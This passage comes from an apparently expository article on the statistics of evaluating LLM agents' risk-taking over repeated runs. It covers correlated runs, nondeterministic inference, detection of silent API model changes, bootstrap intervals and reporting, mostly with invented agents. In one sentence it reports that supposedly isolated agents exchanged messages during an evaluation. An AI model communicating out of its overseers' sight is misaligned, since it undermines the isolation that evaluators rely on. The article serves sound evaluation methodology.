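Independent and identically distributed runs are always exchangeable, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same product. But exchangeable runs need not be independent. Suppose a researcher picks one prompt wording at random and uses it for all 100 of the invented Agent A's runs. Reordering the results doesn't change their joint probability, so the runs are exchangeable. With an ICC of 0.60, however, a high stake in the first run makes a high stake in the second more likely, because the wording is then more likely to be a bold one. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden condition once and then made independent runs under it.

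A permutation test comparing two agents requires only that their pooled runs be exchangeable when the agents behave alike. The usual standard error also requires the runs to be independent. A single batch of runs can't reveal dependence caused by something they all share, because the shared factor doesn't vary within the batch. Detecting it takes several batches, each started separately.

### Memory carried from one run to the next

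Suppose the invented Agent A keeps a notes file containing its last stake. In half of its runs it copies that stake, and in the other half it chooses afresh. Successive runs then have a correlation of 0.5, runs two apart have 0.25, and runs $k$ apart have $0.5^k$. These runs aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring runs resemble each other more than distant ones. Over a long series, the agent still chooses each stake as often as before, but the variance of the mean is larger. With a correlation of $\rho$ between successive runs, it is

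$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \cdot \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For $\rho = 0.5$, the last factor is 3, so the 100 runs give about as much information as 33 independent ones. The standard error of Agent A's mean rises from 2.5 to 4.3 points. If Agent B's runs are equally correlated, the 95% interval for the 12.5-point gap is about 0 to 25, instead of 5 to 20.

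With 100 runs, the average value of d hardly changes. A batch of only ten contains too few independent stakes to show their full spread, so the sample variance is 18% too low on average. That makes d about 10% too high, on top of the usual small-sample bias. Copying also lowers the estimated overlap. Two identical copies of Agent A with this habit would have an average estimated overlap of about 0.82, compared with 0.90 for independent runs, so they would look almost as different as Agents A and B. A permutation test that shuffles single runs would give significant results for such differences too often, because the shuffling breaks up the stretches of copied stakes.

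Memory can also produce a spurious variance component. If the researcher made ten runs in a row with each wording and cleared the memory file only when the wording changed, the ICC for wordings would be about 0.18 even if the wording had no effect.

Clearing the agent's memory file before every run solves these problems. If the agent will keep its memory between runs when deployed, the researcher should instead repeat whole sequences of runs, starting each sequence with an empty file, and count each sequence as one observation.

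### Shared environments, messages and seeds

Runs that share an environment can also become less alike. If ten runs with the same wording draw on one account, a large early stake leaves less for the others. If the runs for each wording always spend their whole account, every wording has the same average stake, and the estimated variance component for wording is negative. A negative estimate may therefore come from competition between runs rather than from noise. In this case, the usual standard error is too large.

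Sharing an environment can also affect comparisons between agents. If Agents A and B trade in the same simulated market, B's purchases may raise the prices that A faces. The values of d and overlap then describe how the agents behave together, and either could be larger or smaller than if they had traded separately.

Agents may also communicate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation. If messages gave every pair of Agent A's 100 runs a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$, and the runs would provide about as much information about the agent's mean as nine independent runs. Even a million such runs would provide no more than ten independent runs would. The variance within the batch would be about 10% too low and d would be about 5% too high, because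 the within-batch variance excludes the variation that the runs share. Two separate batches from the same agent would have an estimated overlap of roughly 0.7. With only one batch, the researcher would attribute all the observed variance to repetition and miss the shared component.

If all 100 of Agent A's runs use the same random seed, and the server repeats its calculations exactly, the runs will be identical. Their standard deviation is zero, so d against another agent tested this way can't be calculated, and the overlap between the two agents can only be 0 or 1. If both agents instead use the same set of 100 different seeds, their runs are paired. If paired stakes had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall from 3.7 to 2.6 points. Cohen's d and the overlap would stay the same, because neither uses the pairing. In practice the correlation will probably often be weaker,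 because once the agents' texts diverge, the same random number selects from different tokens.

### Why identical requests get different answers

On a shared server, a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because other users' requests change the batch size and therefore the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server would normally repeat its results exactly if it received the same requests from all its users again, but each user controls only their own. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that these rounding differences significantly affect tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and have almost no effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1.

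*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that ruled out the effects of batching by sending every request alone and in a fixed order. The answers could still differ, because servers often store their calculations for the opening text of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once, and therefore how it rounds.

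This kind of storage can create an order effect. Suppose that at temperature 0 the invented Agent A stakes 25% in its first run, before the server has stored the prompt, and 50% in the 99 runs that reuse the stored prompt. The 100 runs then contain only two different calculations. The standard deviation is 2.5 points, so a small difference in mean stake between Agent A and another equally steady agent would give a very large d.

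If batch sizes vary at random between requests, they add only a little variance within a condition, which slightly lowers d. They are a bigger problem if they differ between the agents, for instance because one ran at night and the other at peak hours. Rounding alone may not shift the means much, but a busy server can also cause timeouts.

Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can prevent most of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode in which the batch size no longer affects the order of additions. According to *Same Request, Different Answer*, users have to switch this mode on, and the mode's published speed tests ran without stored prompts, so they don't show how much it slows the model in normal use. Users of a hosted model have fewer options. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns that identical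 requests may produce slightly different outputs, and provides a seed setting and a system fingerprint to help users track changes.

### A change halfway through

Changing the model itself can matter much more than rounding. Suppose someone changed the model behind the invented Agent A after its first 50 runs, and the totals were the same as before.

| Share in the risky asset | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Mean |
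|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, first 50 runs (invented) | 8 | 20 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| Agent A, last 50 runs (invented) | 2 | 10 | 23 | 11 | 4 | 52.5 |

Each half's mean is 8.75 points from the overall mean of 43.75, so the difference between the halves accounts for 77 (8.75 squared) of Agent A's total variance of 617, or 12%. An analysis that ignored time would include this 12% in run-to-run variation and give a standard deviation of 25.0 points, compared with about 23.5 within each half.

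Although the share is only 12%, the change in Agent A greatly alters its comparison with Agent B. If B stayed the same and the two agents' variances get equal weight, d is about 0.84 before the change and 0.15 after it, and the overlap rises from 0.69 to 0.89. The pooled values, d = 0.48 and an overlap of 0.80, describe neither period, and someone choosing between the agents now needs the later values. Agent A's early and late runs differ by d = 0.75, more than the pooled difference between the two agents.

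Changes like this are most misleading when they happen during the comparison. Lin describes a study that measures a model before and after a treatment, with an unannounced update in between. The update's effects then look like effects of the treatment. However, an update doesn't always change the behaviour of interest. Lin also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable for about four months, across two versions of the model.

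### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

The most direct check is to compare early runs with late ones. In the invented example, the two halves differ by 17.5 points, or 3.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But with 50 runs in each half, a shift of 9 points or less would go unnoticed at least half the time. The researcher should also choose the dividing point in advance, because trying every possible point will often turn up an apparent change in a stable system.

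Tests that compare the model's text can detect smaller changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two sets of answers to the same prompts and count the positions at which pairs of answers match. If $\bar{k}_{PP}$ and $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ are the average numbers of matches within each set, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average between the sets, their measure is

$$\bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

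The test statistic averages zero when both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Shuffling answers between the sets shows how large it could be by chance. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect altered versions of a model, including versions with lower numerical precision or hidden watermarks in their text. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

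Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced a different distribution of text than Meta's published weights did. One service, Perplexity, failed every test, and its answers to a sample prompt looked less varied than the original model's. An agent built on such a service could have a higher d simply because its behaviour varied less.

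The same test can compare a service with its own earlier answers, but repeating it every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token of output and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. They monitored 189 services for a combined 42.8 years and found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 a year per service. At that rate, a month-long experiment on one service would have about a 7% chance of including a suspected change. The rate ranged from zero for OpenAI's services to 2.2 a year for Fireworks' services.

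*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for model changes that uses only the output, because only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reveal token probabilities. The test uses short prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. To find them, the researchers send each candidate prompt three times at temperature 0 and keep those that get more than one answer. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the answers disappears. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services, or about 2.4 changes per service per year. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of the changes. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because these were mostly inexpensive services and the threshold for a change was different.

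Tests this sensitive will also flag changes that have no effect on the behaviour score. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the difference in two services' answers and the difference in their accuracy ($R^2 = 0.39$). When such a test flags a change, the researcher still needs to repeat the task itself to learn whether the agent takes more risk than before.

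### Interleaving, time stamps and blocks

A researcher can prevent some changes by using a *pinned* version of the model, a dated release that the provider promises not to replace. Downloading an open model gives more control. For the rest of the condition, Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying the agent's memory, retrieved documents, list of tools and environment.

Some changes will still get through, so the order of the runs matters. If all of Agent A's runs came before an update and all of Agent B's after it, a 17.5-point shift caused by the update would look like a difference between the agents. Randomising the order of the 200 runs exposes both agents to the update about equally, so an effect that is the same for both cancels out of the gap in means. If the update affects only one agent, as in the invented example, the gap changes over time, and the researcher can detect this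 only if each run has a time stamp.

Interleaving runs can make agents look more alike than they are if they share a memory. Suppose the invented agents take turns in random order, and each copies the last stake in a shared file in half of its runs, whichever agent made that stake. The gap between their means would fall from 12.5 to 6.25 points, and their overlap would rise from 0.80 to 0.90. Each agent therefore needs to have its own memory or start each run fresh.

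Even in random order, one agent may happen to make more of the early runs. The researcher can prevent this by dividing the experiment into blocks, for example ten blocks each containing ten runs of each agent in random order. A permutation test should then shuffle the agent labels only within each block, so that it compares runs made at about the same time.

If the runs within a batch influence one another, the researcher should randomly assign whole batches to the agents and compute the p-value by shuffling the agent labels of whole batches. With too few batches, the p-value can't be very small. For two agents with five batches each, there are only 252 possible assignments, and swapping the two agents' labels doesn't change the overlap, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/252, or about 0.008.

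The time stamps can also be used to check for memory by correlating each score with the next. For 100 independent runs, this correlation is typically within about 0.1 of zero, so a true correlation of 0.5 would be obvious but one of 0.1 could easily be missed.

### What users can't check from outside

Garcia-Lorite and Merino start every run with a new connection and no earlier context, but acknowledge that nobody can verify that runs are independent when a closed model is reached through an external service. The user can't see which other requests shared a batch, whether the server reused stored calculations, or which machine handled each run. A pinned version name shows which model the provider intends to run, but the user can't inspect the model behind it.

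The tests for a changed model reveal little about the cause. Tracking token probabilities doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about the cause, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. A provider could also hide a change by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the old model.

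*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses that problem with prompts that look like ordinary requests. Its test ranks the service's answer to each prompt among answers from a reference copy that the researcher runs locally. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. But nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model, so outsiders can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. That comparison won't show a change made before the first recorded answer.

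Even the provider may not know that a system has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a fault made the invented Agent A stake nothing in a random 16% of its runs, its mean would fall by 7 points. Comparing early runs with late ones wouldn't reveal the fault if it lasted for the whole experiment.

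## How many runs are needed and what a report should contain

The number of runs an experiment needs depends on which figure the researcher wants to estimate and how precisely. The 100 runs of each invented agent are enough to show that Agent B stakes more on average with the wordings tested, but not to estimate Cohen's d precisely.

### Intervals for d and the probability of superiority

For independent runs with roughly bell-shaped scores, the standard error of d is approximately

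$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{n_A+n_B}{n_A n_B} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_A+n_B)}}$$

The first term comes from the uncertainty in the two means and the second from the uncertainty in the pooled standard deviation. With 100 runs per agent, the standard error is 0.14, so the d of 0.48 has a 95% interval of about 0.20 to 0.76. On Cohen's scale, that runs from small to almost large. With ten runs per agent, the interval is about −0.4 to 1.4, so the researcher couldn't tell which agent takes more risk. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 790 runs per agent.

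Cohen's h has a simpler standard error, $\sqrt{1/n_A + 1/n_B}$. For staking at least three quarters of the budget, h is 0.44 and the resulting interval is 0.16 to 0.72.

To find the standard error of the probability of superiority, the researcher calculates, for each run of Agent A, the share of Agent B's runs that staked more, counting ties as half. These 100 shares have a variance of 0.063. The matching shares for Agent B's runs have a variance of 0.080. Dividing each variance by 100, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.038, so the interval around 0.63 is 0.55 to 0.70. The interval for Cliff's delta is 0.11 to 0.40.

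These formulas all assume independent runs. If each agent had ten wordings of its own with ten runs each, the researcher could instead divide the clustered standard error of the gap by the pooled standard deviation of 26.2 points. The interval for d would then be about 0.30 to 0.65 for the wordings tested and about −0.3 to 1.2 for new wordings.

### Resampling whole wordings

Overlap and variance components have no equally simple formula that works for clustered runs. The usual method is a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole groups:

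1. Draw ten wordings at random from Agent A's ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all ten runs of every wording drawn. Do the same for Agent B, or reuse the same draw if both agents had the same wordings.
3. Calculate the overlap, d or variance components from these runs, treating a wording drawn twice as two wordings.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

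This interval applies to new wordings. To get an interval for further runs with the same wordings, the researcher keeps all ten wordings and resamples only the runs within each. The resulting interval is about 5% too narrow with ten runs per wording and 29% too narrow with two.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks of 99 problems with five runs each. Intervals made by resampling whole problems contained the true average for new problems in 93.5% to 94.8% of the simulations, close to the intended 95%. Intervals that treated all 495 runs as independent contained it in only 60% to 72%.

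The bootstrap works less well with few clusters, and ten wordings are far fewer than 99 problems. Resampling ten wordings understates the standard error by about 5%, and the percentiles don't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread of all wordings from only ten. For the invented Agent A's mean stake, the bootstrap interval would be about 32 to 55, but it should be 30 to 58. With five wordings, the interval would be 37% too narrow.

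The problem is worse for variance components. Because the resamples contain duplicated wordings, their between-wording component would average about 330 instead of 370. If wording effects are normally distributed, a standard calculation gives an interval of about 160 to 1,290 for this component, 190 to 340 for the component within wordings, and 0.38 to 0.84 for the ICC. Ten wordings are therefore enough to show that wording matters, but too few to estimate the size of its effect precisely.

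For overlap, resampling also adds to the downward bias. If all the invented runs were independent, resampling them would give an interval of about 0.67 to 0.90 around the observed overlap of 0.80. If the share of runs at each stake level varied between wordings as much as the stakes themselves do, the standard error for new wordings would be about 2.5 times as large, and the interval would be too wide to be useful.

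*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) sets aside one of its own results because it came from resampling only seven tasks, and the paper's simulations had not validated the method for fewer than 20 tasks. But ignoring that runs are clustered by task isn't a safe alternative. In the same paper, a guarantee that did so should have failed at most 5% of the time, but it failed in 17.5% of resamples on one data set where runs of the same task were very similar.

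### Behaviour that never occurred

Resampling can't produce an outcome that isn't in the data. The invented Agent C never staked 75% in its 100 runs, so every resample would also give a rate of zero. The usual standard error formula, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, fails too, because it gives zero when $p$ is zero.

The researcher can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making zero cases in 100 runs too surprising. If the rate is $p$, the chance of no cases in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

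$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour never appears in 100 runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3%. At that rate, a bank that used the agent 10,000 times would see the behaviour about 300 times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a single case.

If the rate differs between wordings, the 3% limit still holds for an equal mix of the wordings tested, but not for new wordings. In the extreme case, where each wording either always or never triggers the behaviour, the 100 runs would amount to only ten observations, and the upper limit on the share of wordings that trigger it would be 26%.

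### More wordings or more runs

As with benchmark questions, the standard error of an agent's mean over all wordings depends on the number of wordings, $g$, and the number of runs of each, $m$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{g} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{gm}}$$

For the invented Agent A, with components of 370 and 247, this gives:

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Total runs | Standard error (invented data) |
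|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.5 |

Spreading the original 100 runs over 50 wordings halves the standard error. If a new wording costs $c_w$ to write and check and a run costs $c_r$, the best number of runs per wording is

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2} \cdot \frac{c_w}{c_r}}$$

For Agent A, ten runs per wording would be the best choice only if a new wording cost as much as 150 runs.

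One run per wording gives the most precise mean for a given number of runs, but then the researcher can't separate the two variance components. Similarly, *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that for a fixed set of tasks with one run each, a valid interval may have to stay wide even if every task always gives the same result, because single runs give no evidence that repeated runs would agree. Two or three runs per wording are therefore a sensible compromise. For yes-or-no outcomes, a statistical model can also pool information across tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that estimates from five trials per task closely followed a reference based on 80.

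A researcher who can't predict how many runs are necessary can add runs until the interval is narrow enough. This is safer than stopping when the difference becomes significant, because the interval's width doesn't depend directly on which agent is ahead. Testing for significance after every ten runs, up to 100 per agent, would find a difference between two identical agents about 19% of the time. *CELEUS* (2026) bases stopping on width and uses intervals designed for repeated checking. In its tests, the final interval missed the true value less than 5% of the time, although this doesn't guarantee that every interim interval was valid.

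### What repetition gained in two studies

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts per problem and five runs per prompt, for a total of 15,840 runs. Repeating each problem can reduce the variance of a model's score by at most a factor of $1 + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$, compared with running it once. The median factor was 1.34, so repetition could narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. The largest possible narrowing for any model was 23%.

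Repetition helped so little because about 80% of the problems were solved in either all five runs or none. Zhou and colleagues warn that the limit applies to one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. It could be higher for agents that take many steps. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had mixed results on 37% of its tasks over five runs, compared with about 20% here. For the invented Agent A, the factor is 1.67, which makes the interval at most 23% narrower.

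These limits apply to the score of a single model. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repetition can help much more when comparing two models. When both models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, but the run-to-run variation does not. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, run-to-run variation contributed about twice as much to the standard error of the difference as the choice of problems did, so averaging over enough runs could narrow the interval for the difference by about 55%.

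The same happens with the invented agents if they share ten wordings and half of the between-wording component is an interaction. If both agents have Agent A's components, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for their gap by up to 35%. Because of the interaction, only more wordings can narrow it further.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used an earlier data set to judge whether their sample was large enough. They asked models how monetary gains and losses would feel, and had them choose between gambles and sure amounts. The main study had 30 simulated participants per model, each a separate series of requests, and the earlier data set had 60. To compare the two sizes, they repeatedly drew between 5 and 60 participants from the earlier data, recalculated their estimates and recorded how much these varied. They did the same for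 the number of trials per participant.

Halving the sample raised the standard errors by about 41%, as theory predicts. Marks and Vollberg considered this acceptable because returning to the larger sample would have lowered a typical standard error by only 0.5% of the estimate, and by less than 5% of the estimate in 94% of cases.

That comparison can make a loss of precision look too small. One of their estimates, λ, measures loss aversion, with 1 meaning none. Its median standard error was 0.033 with 30 participants and 0.021 with 60. An estimate of 1.05 would be 1.5 standard errors from 1 in the smaller sample and 2.4 in the larger, which could change the conclusion. Comparing the standard errors with the difference the researcher wants to detect is more informative. The method takes few resources and is useful as long as the pilot resembles the main study. Marks and Vollberg changed the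 wording of their prompts between the pilot and the main study and did not test whether the variation stayed the same.

### Where simple intervals fail

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) summarises a paper by Evan Miller that made five recommendations:

- report standard errors based on the central limit theorem
- cluster them when questions are related, such as several about one passage
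- average repeated answers when the model reasons step by step
- compare models question by question
- calculate in advance how many questions are necessary to detect a given difference

On popular benchmarks, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. Under the last recommendation, a researcher would need about 70 independent runs of each invented agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12.5-point gap between them.

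Miller's advice applies to what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy. Simple intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST says that evaluators should disclose the extra assumptions made by the regression models Keller and colleagues favour, and that these models provide some ways to check those assumptions. With only ten wordings, such checks would have little power.

Bowyer and colleagues object to relying on the central limit theorem when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues suggest that ignoring clustering is usually the bigger problem. With 99 problems, a clustered interval based on the theorem captured the true average 92.7% to 94.9% of the time, far more often than the interval that ignored clustering. Bowyer and colleagues' objection is strongest for very small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%, as when a behaviour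 never occurred.

There is still little official advice on measuring risk-taking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends balancing statistical power against cost when choosing the number of test items and trials, and documenting every change to the procedure. But it does not cover evaluations of agents or of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

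### A sample report on Agents A and B

This report assumes that each agent had ten prompt wordings of its own. Every detail is invented.

| Entry | Invented report |
|---|---|
| Condition | Pinned versions A-1.4 and B-2.0, temperature 0.7, same simulated market, no memory between runs; all 20 wordings attached |
| Dates and order | 3–5 March 2026, in ten blocks of ten runs per agent, in random order within each block |
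| Early and late runs | Mean stakes in the first and last 50 runs: 44.5% and 43.0% for A, 55.5% and 57.0% for B |
| Target population | Further runs with the same versions and wordings; results for new wordings given separately |
| Unit of analysis | The run for the same wordings, the wording for new ones |
| Stopping rule | 100 completed runs per agent, fixed in advance |
| Exclusions | Three runs of A and one of B timed out before staking anything and were replaced; counting them as zero stakes would give means of 42.5% and 55.7% |
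| Runs at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | A: 10, 30, 40, 15, 5. B: 5, 20, 35, 25, 15 |
| Mean and standard deviation | A: 43.75 and 25.0. B: 56.25 and 27.4 |
| Raw difference | 12.5 points; 95% interval 8 to 17 for the same wordings, −7 to 32 for new ones |
| Cohen's d | 0.48, using the pooled standard deviation of single runs over all wordings; 0.30 to 0.65 for the same wordings, −0.3 to 1.2 for new ones |
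| Overlap | 0.80 over the five stake levels; about 0.67 to 0.90 for the same wordings, from a calculation that treats runs as independent and is therefore slightly cautious; no interval for new wordings |
| Variance components | Between wordings: 370 for A, 445 for B. Within wordings: 247 and 297. ICC 0.60 for each, interval 0.38 to 0.84 |
| Rare outcomes | Staked everything: 5% of A's runs (2 to 11%) and 15% of B's (9 to 24%). Tried to borrow money: never, upper limit 3% for each agent with the same wordings |

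Readers need the version, settings and dates to avoid applying the results to a model that has since changed. The settings may need a caveat if the requested values might not have been applied. Marks and Vollberg requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but three of their models may not have used it, and the service they used didn't report the temperature applied. Without that caveat, a reader might attribute a difference in spread to the models when it came from the temperature. Comparing early and late runs helps avoid mistaking the effect of an update for a stable difference between agents.

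If a report doesn't state its target population, readers could take the interval of 8 to 17 points as a prediction for their own prompts. Stating the unit of analysis lets readers see that the interval for new wordings is so much wider because it depends on 20 wordings rather than 200 runs. Readers also need the stopping rule to know that the researcher didn't keep adding runs until the gap became significant.

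Exclusions matter because a failed run can look like a cautious one or drop out of the average. A report should also cover errors in reading the answers. Marks and Vollberg's software recorded the last number in each reply, but Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the software recorded a number from the explanation. They found the error by checking the stored replies.

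The counts are needed because two agents that always stake about half can have the same means as two that stake all or nothing. The raw difference shows how much money is involved, which a "medium" effect size does not. Naming the standardiser helps readers avoid comparing this d with one from a single prompt or a lower temperature, and listing the stake levels helps them avoid comparing the overlap with one based on wider bins. The variance components show that someone using one fixed prompt should expect Agent A's stakes to have a standard deviation of about 15.7 points, rather than 25. The upper limit for borrowing is needed because an agent that never borrowed in 100 runs may still borrow in a later one.

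A researcher who tests several behaviours should also say which comparison was the main one, so that readers don't mistake the most striking of many results for a planned finding. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, corrects its main tests for multiple comparisons and labels the others exploratory.

When runs are expensive, a report should drop overlap first, because its downward bias is too large with ten runs per agent. It can also omit the variance components if each wording has only one run, and d adds little when its interval is ±0.9. The report should still include the individual scores, the raw difference and its interval. It should also state the version, dates, target population, stopping rule and exclusions, which require no extra runs.

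A small experiment can still be informative if it spreads its runs across different wordings. With ten runs per agent, each using a different wording, the estimated gap between the invented agents would have a standard error of 11.7 points for new wordings. Running every wording ten times, for a total of 100 runs per agent, would only reduce the standard error to 9.3 points.
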